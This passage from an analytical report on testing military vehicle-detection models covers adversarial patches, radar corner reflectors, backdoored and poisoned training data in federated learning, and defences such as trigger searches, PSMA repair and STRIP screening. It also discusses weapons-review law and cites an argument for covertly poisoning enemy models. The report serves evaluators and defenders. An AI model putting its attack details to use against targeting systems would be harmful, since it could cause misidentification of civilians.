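The more recent *ARMOR* (2026) presents a way of training aerial detectors to resist such patterns. Unlike RAND's test, it found a physical patch nearly as effective as a digital one. With the physical patch, the undefended detector's confidence was only 0.01, while the specially trained detector's was 0.75. When motion blurred the cars, the figures were 0.11 and 0.59. The patterns, cameras and distances may differ enough from RAND's to explain the disagreement.

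*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test that an evaluator could copy. The test uses footage of cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up, both above the height at which RAND's patterns failed. The printed patches lie on the roof or around the car, and the cars are parked or moving, in sun or shade.

A pattern that fools one model may be easy for another to find. Van Etten tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 separate test images. He questions whether patches that are so easy to detect count as camouflage.

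The detector was trained on the same ten patches it was tested on, so its score is weak evidence that it could find new ones. AutoDetect's result is better evidence that artificial patterns stand out, because it was tested on patches it had not been trained on. Neither result applies to triggers that look like ordinary markings.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds one image from echoes received at many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and in any weather, but untrained people find the grainy images hard to read.

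Published accuracy figures for radar make target recognition look easier than it is. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, notes that networks often score above 95% on MSTAR, where each image shows a single centred vehicle with little around it. In early experiments on a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, moving the vehicle off centre or rotating it modestly greatly reduced performance.

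The networks may also be relying on the wrong part of the image. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that saliency maps highlighted the ground more than the vehicle. Such a network can seem to resist changes to the vehicle because its output depends little on the vehicle. Saliency maps can mislead, but an evaluator can test this directly by pasting the same vehicle onto different ground. If the label changes, the network has partly learned to recognise the location instead of the vehicle.

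Hou and colleagues studied backdoors in radar models that several organisations train together. In federated learning, each member trains on its own images and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Nobody can inspect all the data, so a dishonest member can poison its own share. The trigger was a bright spot, three pixels by three, that the attackers hid in the image's broad, slowly varying brightness. The table shows results on MSTAR with ten members.

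| How the server combines the changes | Clean accuracy, one dishonest member (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy, three dishonest members (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 92.8 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 98.6 |
| Median | 91.9 | 35.2 | 84.5 | 65.7 |
| Lockdown, an earlier defence | 92.1 | 9.4 | 85.9 | 24.8 |
| NADAFD, the new defence | 93.4 | 2.8 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

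One dishonest member in ten was enough to create a backdoor that worked 85% of the time. The effect was much stronger than anything in the TNO experiments, although a system that labels one centred vehicle is easier to attack than one that has to find several in a scene.

NADAFD looks for unusual disagreement between the members' changes, trains the model on images with realistic radar noise and reduces the influence of members whose changes look suspicious. The formula for the extra training images includes the trigger pattern, which a real defender wouldn't know, so the results may be too optimistic if the experiments used the attackers' actual trigger. NADAFD works only during training, so it can't help someone who buys a finished model.

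Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, designed radar triggers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates. They searched for triggers that worked often and changed the image little, while keeping the model's performance on clean images close to normal. They report better results than five earlier attacks on six kinds of network. But the triggers are patterns of altered pixels, so an attacker would need access to the image file at the time of use, which the TNO team considers unlikely.

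A metal corner reflector is a more realistic tool, because it is cheap and appears as a bright spot on radar. RAND simulated one-foot reflectors and measured mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if both the label and the location are right. Reflectors on the vehicles lowered the score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with a reflector in the centre of each vehicle brought the score back to 56%. RAND didn't report how well the retrained model detected vehicles with reflectors in other positions.

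An enemy also has to account for the direction of the radar. *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that one company, ICEYE, was operating 48 radar satellites in June 2025. It proposes arranging reflectors on and near a tank so that they fool the model from many angles, but tests the arrangement only in simulation.

These studies looked at reflectors that confuse an uncompromised model. A backdoored model could instead have learned to treat a reflector beside a vehicle as a trigger. RAND's random placement test would be a good starting point for checking this. The evaluator would add the same simulated reflector to images of every type of vehicle, count the label changes for each pair of classes, and compare the counts with those from a trusted model.

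### How practical are these attacks?

RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model, the patterns often fail outdoors, and there are usually cheaper ways to hide, such as camouflage nets, which also work on human analysts. The TNO results support similar doubts about poisoning, since the attack required corrupting a large share of the data and visibly damaged the model.

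The RAND conclusion doesn't cover the fault in the invented vehicle classifier. RAND studied how to make a system miss a target and left decoys and other false detections for later work. Labelling an ambulance as a military truck is a false detection. The study also tested patterns computed to fool an uncorrupted model. Those patterns depend on fine detail, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a coarse pattern as the trigger. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a stripe half a metre wide is still five pixels across, while 5-centimetre details are lost.

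RAND's own tests also show that keeping a model secret gives limited protection. In an experiment on small everyday photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still reduced accuracy to 18%.

The main reasons to take poisoning seriously are the radar experiments and a broader argument by Bresnick and Probasco (2026). Their paper, *The Data Is the Target*, argues that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. None of the experiments described here involved a system in military use, and most used digitally added triggers.

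The evidence so far favours those who doubt that printed patterns can hide a moving vehicle from a distant camera. It is still unclear how much of a threat poisoning poses. For a particular buyer, the risk depends less on average success rates than on who could have changed the labels, the simulator or the weights.

Whether people catch an error also depends on what happens after the model gives its answer. In RAND's scenario, people check every vehicle that the system reports as a target, so they could notice the red cross on a striped ambulance. If the model labelled a tank as an ambulance, the image might never reach them. An evaluator should therefore find out which labels lead to human review and test the others especially carefully.

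The US defence research agency DARPA has supported public tools for this kind of testing. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) released Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. It also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which supplied the main patch in the TNO study. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested AutoDetect only on digital patches, and APRICOT could help fill that gap. A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under operational conditions.

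### The Minab strike

Human review helps only if the reviewers have current information. In late February 2026, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the strike killed an estimated 120 children. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the number of civilians killed at nearly 200.

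The US military had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. RUSI considers it almost certain that AI tools played some part in preparing the strike, but attributes the error to people working from faulty historical data.

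Testing an image classifier would not have revealed this fault, because the wrong category was in the database. Finding it would require testing the whole targeting process. For example, an evaluator could record that a practice site's use has changed and check whether the person who approves strikes learns of it.

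## Deciding whether to accept, restrict or reject a model

An evaluator may finish testing with a dozen results, some of them conflicting, and the buyer still needs one decision. It helps to write down before testing which results would lead to rejection, because a buyer who has already paid for a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### Combining the results

Suppose again that 1% of models are subverted, and that two searches each catch 90% of subverted models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. Neither search finds anything in the vehicle classifier. Among 10,000 models, the first search would miss 10 of the 100 subverted ones. The value of the second search depends on how many of those ten it would catch.

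| Relation between the two searches | Subverted models that pass both | Clean models that pass both | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 | 8,019 | 0.01% |
| The second catches half of what the first missed | 5 | 8,019 | 0.06% |
| Same blind spot | 10 | 8,019 | 0.12% |

The table assumes that false alarms are independent. In the last row, the second search adds nothing because the first had already lowered the risk to about 0.1%.

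An evaluator should choose tests that differ in what they can miss. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both look for small masks, so a sepia filter could get past both, as could a category widened to include fishing boats. Replacing one of them with an audit of the training labels would help more than running both, because the audit doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. The audit can't find a change that someone made to the weights after training, but a trigger search might. Behavioural tests on new images can expose either kind of fault if the evaluator thinks to include the right marking.

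The evaluator can measure how much the two searches' misses overlap by running both on the same set of models with planted backdoors. With 144 backdoored models, each search would miss about 14. If the misses were independent, one or two models would escape both searches. If ten escape both, the searches tend to miss the same models. Combining detectors from different TrojAI teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, but Reese and colleagues found that the benefit of combining detectors varied on the holdout models.

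Results can also conflict. With these error rates, one alarm and one negative result cancel out, which returns the risk to 1%. But negative results from other searches can't outweigh a trigger confirmed on new images.

### Rejecting, retraining or restricting

Rejecting the model is the simplest response to a confirmed fault, and usually the right one if another supplier can provide a suitable replacement. The replacement needs the same tests.

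Retraining on trusted data removes faults that came from the supplier's images, labels or weights. The buyer should start from random weights or a public model they trust. They should also check the network's structure, because a backdoor built into it can survive retraining.

The retrained model may be less accurate if there isn't much trusted data. Suppose it makes 600 errors on the vehicle test instead of 300. Under the penalties set earlier, its total would be about 11,420 units. The corrupted model's total was lower, at 8,650 with 30 striped ambulances, so the corrupted model looks like the better choice.

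The adversary decides how many ambulances carry the stripe. Each striped ambulance adds about 98 units to the corrupted model's total, so the retrained model is better once more than 58 of the 1,000 ambulances have the stripe. If all of them did, the corrupted total would be about 104,000. A buyer should compare models at the frequency an adversary could arrange, which may be far higher than the frequency in the test set.

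Restricting use makes most sense when a test result is doubtful or a test has not been run. If nobody has tested the model on images of snowy ground, the buyer can forbid its use over snow until somebody does. The buyer could also use the model only to sort images for analysts, or require a person to check every vehicle it labels as military.

That last restriction works only if reviewers have time to check. *Testing the Limits*, a 2026 legal commentary by Shoker and Dorsey, cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. Before relying on reviewers, the buyer should insert known errors into their work, have them review at the normal pace, and count how many errors they catch.

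### Repairing a backdoored model

A repair tries to remove the backdoor while keeping the rest of the model. The table shows results from TrojAI's June 2024 image-classification track.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards (%) | Clean accuracy of backdoored models (%) | Clean accuracy of clean models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 |
| PSMA, rejecting suspicious images | 20 | 84 | 91 |
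| PSMA, correcting internal activity | 7 | 96 | 98 |

Pruning deletes some of the network's weights. Here it seriously damaged models, even those with no backdoor, and about a quarter of attacks still worked. PSMA, from SRI International, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a second network that compares the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on reference images. This network then either rejects the image or corrects the activity so that the model gives the right label.

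Reese and colleagues report two fidelity scores for the correcting version, 0.94 and 0.97. If half of the test models were clean, 0.94 fits the other figures in the table better.

Even this version would leave the vehicle classifier less safe than a clean one. With a 7% attack success rate, the classifier would label about 70 in every 1,000 striped ambulances as military trucks, compared with about 10 for the clean model. SRI trained PSMA on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, so PSMA might do worse on a painted stripe.

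PSMA depends on its reference images too. On models from the September 2022 round, the correcting version left an attack success rate of 18%. The rate rose to 29% when the reference images came from a different source, and to 26% when 5 of the 300 were poisoned.

Other repairs change the weights. ETF-FT, from the University of California San Diego, replaces the final layer with fixed weights that treat all classes symmetrically, then retrains the other layers on a small set of clean images. Reese and colleagues consider ETF-FT and SEAM promising but conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

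A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor is left after a repair. A partial repair could also make what remains harder to find, since some TrojAI detectors did badly on weak triggers. The buyer should therefore treat a repaired model as a new one and repeat all the tests.

### Screening images during use

A buyer can also look for triggers in each image as it arrives. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends the incoming image with many clean ones and runs the model on every blend. Blending should make the model less sure about an ordinary image. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model tends to stay confident in the attacker's label. STRIP measures this with the average entropy,

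*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sums run over the *N* blends and the classes, and *p* is the probability the model gives a class. If the vehicle model gives one class 97% and the other three 1% each on every blend, *H* is 0.24. If it gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, *H* is 1.85. STRIP rejects images with unusually low values.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of images with triggers when the threshold was set to reject 1% of clean images. It would be less reliable for the orange stripe, which triggers the backdoor only on ambulances. Blending a striped ambulance with a picture of a tank may hide the features that the backdoor needs, so the model could become unsure, as it would with an ordinary image.

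Later methods look for other signs. DUBIOUS and DBMAP, from the company Peraton, alter clean images in many ways to estimate the normal range of the model's outputs, then reject any image whose outputs fall outside it. They work better if the user can assume a particular kind of trigger. Boston University's team switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its confidence changed, assuming the change would be smaller when a trigger was present.

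PSMA's screening decisions were right 81% of the time with one reference image, 87% with ten and 90% with 300. Suppose the vehicle classifier receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them with a trigger, and a screen wrongly judges 10% of the images with a trigger and 10% of those without. It would catch nine of the ten images with triggers and reject 999 clean ones. A person would need almost 17 hours to check the rejected images at a minute each. A screen with 1% error rates would reject about 100 clean images.

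Reese and colleagues suggest using a quick screen first, then examining the rejected images more thoroughly. Keeping those images could also help an evaluator spot a marking they share. The system shouldn't give a rejected image a default label, and the buyer should plan for an opponent who tries to overload the reviewers by deliberately causing rejections.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version and conditions tested. The buyer should record a hash of the accepted weights and software and check it whenever the system starts. Some changes require repeating the whole evaluation, and others only part of it.

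| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or relabelled training images | The data search and every test of the model |
| New weights, including compression for a smaller computer | Searches of the model and all behavioural tests |
| New camera, height or viewing angle | Subgroup tests, paired tests and searches for altered inputs |
| New region or kind of vehicle | The written definition, the penalties and the test set |
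| New filter or screening step | Attacks on the whole chain |
| Reports of a new enemy marking | A paired test of that marking |

After an update, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same images and look at where they disagree, even if their accuracy is the same.

The backdoor detector may also need retesting. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to changes in network design or source data but extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

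The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has a similar rule. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must get it again if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those in the original approval. A new enemy tactic can therefore require a new review even if the model hasn't changed.

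### What weapons rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe any technical tests, including tests for poisoning or evasion. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, suggests that checks on a system's resistance to interference should ideally be part of this review. A lawyer could hardly judge whether a targeting system can distinguish civilians from soldiers without evidence of how it performs. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies.

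Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing to show that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also directs the military services to design AI systems that can withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

The directive's statement of policy doesn't mention poisoned data or backdoors. A buyer could argue that its rules on tampering and auditable data sources cover them, but those rules don't require anyone to search the training images or the weights. The NOTUS news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

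It also applies only to weapon systems, so a program that labels images for analysts may not be covered, even if its labels later lead to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

The directive may already have changed or may change soon, so a buyer should check which version is in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the update as unfinished.

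Congress may also write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill from June. The bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work against adaptive adversaries, and would create a repository for reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

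British and NATO principles are more general. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require AI systems to be reliable, robust and secure, with regular testing, and its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies them to individual projects. NATO's 2021 strategy calls for testing and assurance of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, and warns of interference and sabotage. None of these principles specifies a test for poisoning or evasion, so a contract that cites only them should list those tests separately.

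### Who may test a targeting model

In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The Arms Control Association also reports that a new Pentagon policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

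That dispute was about how the military may use a model, but it also raised the question of who decides whether a model is fit for that use. Shoker and Dorsey, who are mainly concerned with language models that help choose and rank targets, object to leaving the decision to either the companies or the military. The companies that make these models set most of their own safety standards, and their usual tests don't cover the law of war or military decisions.

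Shoker and Dorsey want independent auditors to examine the whole system before deployment, including the data, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. States would have to show that the system can operate within the law.

An auditor would need access from both the supplier and the military. The supplier has the weights and perhaps the training data, while the military has the real images and the people who use the results. An auditor with the weights but no military images couldn't tell whether the model misreads ambulances in the places where the military will use it.

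According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the US memorandum NSPM-11 places responsibility for AI within military and intelligence chains of command, whereas the Biden administration emphasised testing through civilian institutions. The memorandum is also intended to limit suppliers' freedom to interrupt or modify their models during national security missions.

An acceptance test means little if the supplier can replace the model the next day, which is a good reason to limit the supplier's ability to change it after delivery. But that limit could also delay a correction if the supplier later discovers a backdoor. A contract could let the supplier propose changes and let the military install them only after a new test.

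The case for outside testing is stronger than some of the evidence Shoker and Dorsey offer for it. They cite a count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the 2026 war, but that number can't show how many deaths AI tools caused or prevented. A better example is the Pentagon's claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. No independent party has verified this figure, and it measures speed, not accuracy.

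The US military's capacity for such checks has also shrunk. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

### Who answers for harm when an opponent deceives the classifier

Military deception is generally lawful, and a bomb that misses because of an enemy trick is still an attack by the side that dropped it. Kwik asks when this stops being true for AI. If an opponent makes a classifier label people at a market as soldiers, the opponent may have more influence over who dies than the side that owns the weapon.

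No treaty deals with this directly. Kwik proposes that the opponent becomes the attacker, with an attacker's duties to protect civilians, if it intended or could reasonably foresee violent harm. The examples here are invented.

| What the opponent causes | Example | Is the opponent the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the user's own forces | The user's trucks read as enemy trucks | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | A civilian bus read as an armoured vehicle | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
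| False targets of any kind | Tanks reported in empty streets | If the harm was foreseeable |
| Missed targets | Tanks read as civilian trucks | Usually not |
| A general loss of accuracy | More errors in every class | If the harm was foreseeable |

Under this test, planting a backdoor is more likely to count as an attack than ordinary poisoning is, because someone with a trigger controls when the errors happen. Someone who only lowers a model's accuracy may not know where or when the other side will use the model.

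The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement by a group of legal experts, is more cautious. It shifts responsibility to a hacker who intends indiscriminate strikes, but seems to leave it with the weapon's owner if the hacker only foresees them. Kwik would hold the hacker responsible in both cases, because even a careful owner may be unable to see the altered pattern before the weapon fires.

One worry is that owners could then blame the enemy for their own poor testing. Kwik replies that the owner must still monitor the system, step in when it endangers civilians and make it resistant to manipulation. These duties cover only manipulations that the owner could foresee and identify. An owner who recklessly approved a model built from unsafe data would be easier to blame than one who took all reasonable precautions but still missed a sophisticated backdoor. The evaluator's records could therefore become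 evidence of what the owner knew and checked.

The law is also unclear when an opponent makes a tank look like an ambulance to the classifier. Feigning protected status to deceive an enemy can be perfidy, which the law of war prohibits. Kwik thinks that the rule is about deceiving people and that a machine following its program can't be deceived in that sense. The argument that this is perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the label "ambulance" and cancels the strike.

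The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, argues that the United States should covertly poison its enemies' models. Conti warns that if a poisoned model harms civilians, the enemy may try to blame the United States. To reduce the danger, he recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That should protect civilians better than general poisoning, but under Kwik's test the added control would make the United States more likely to count as the attacker.
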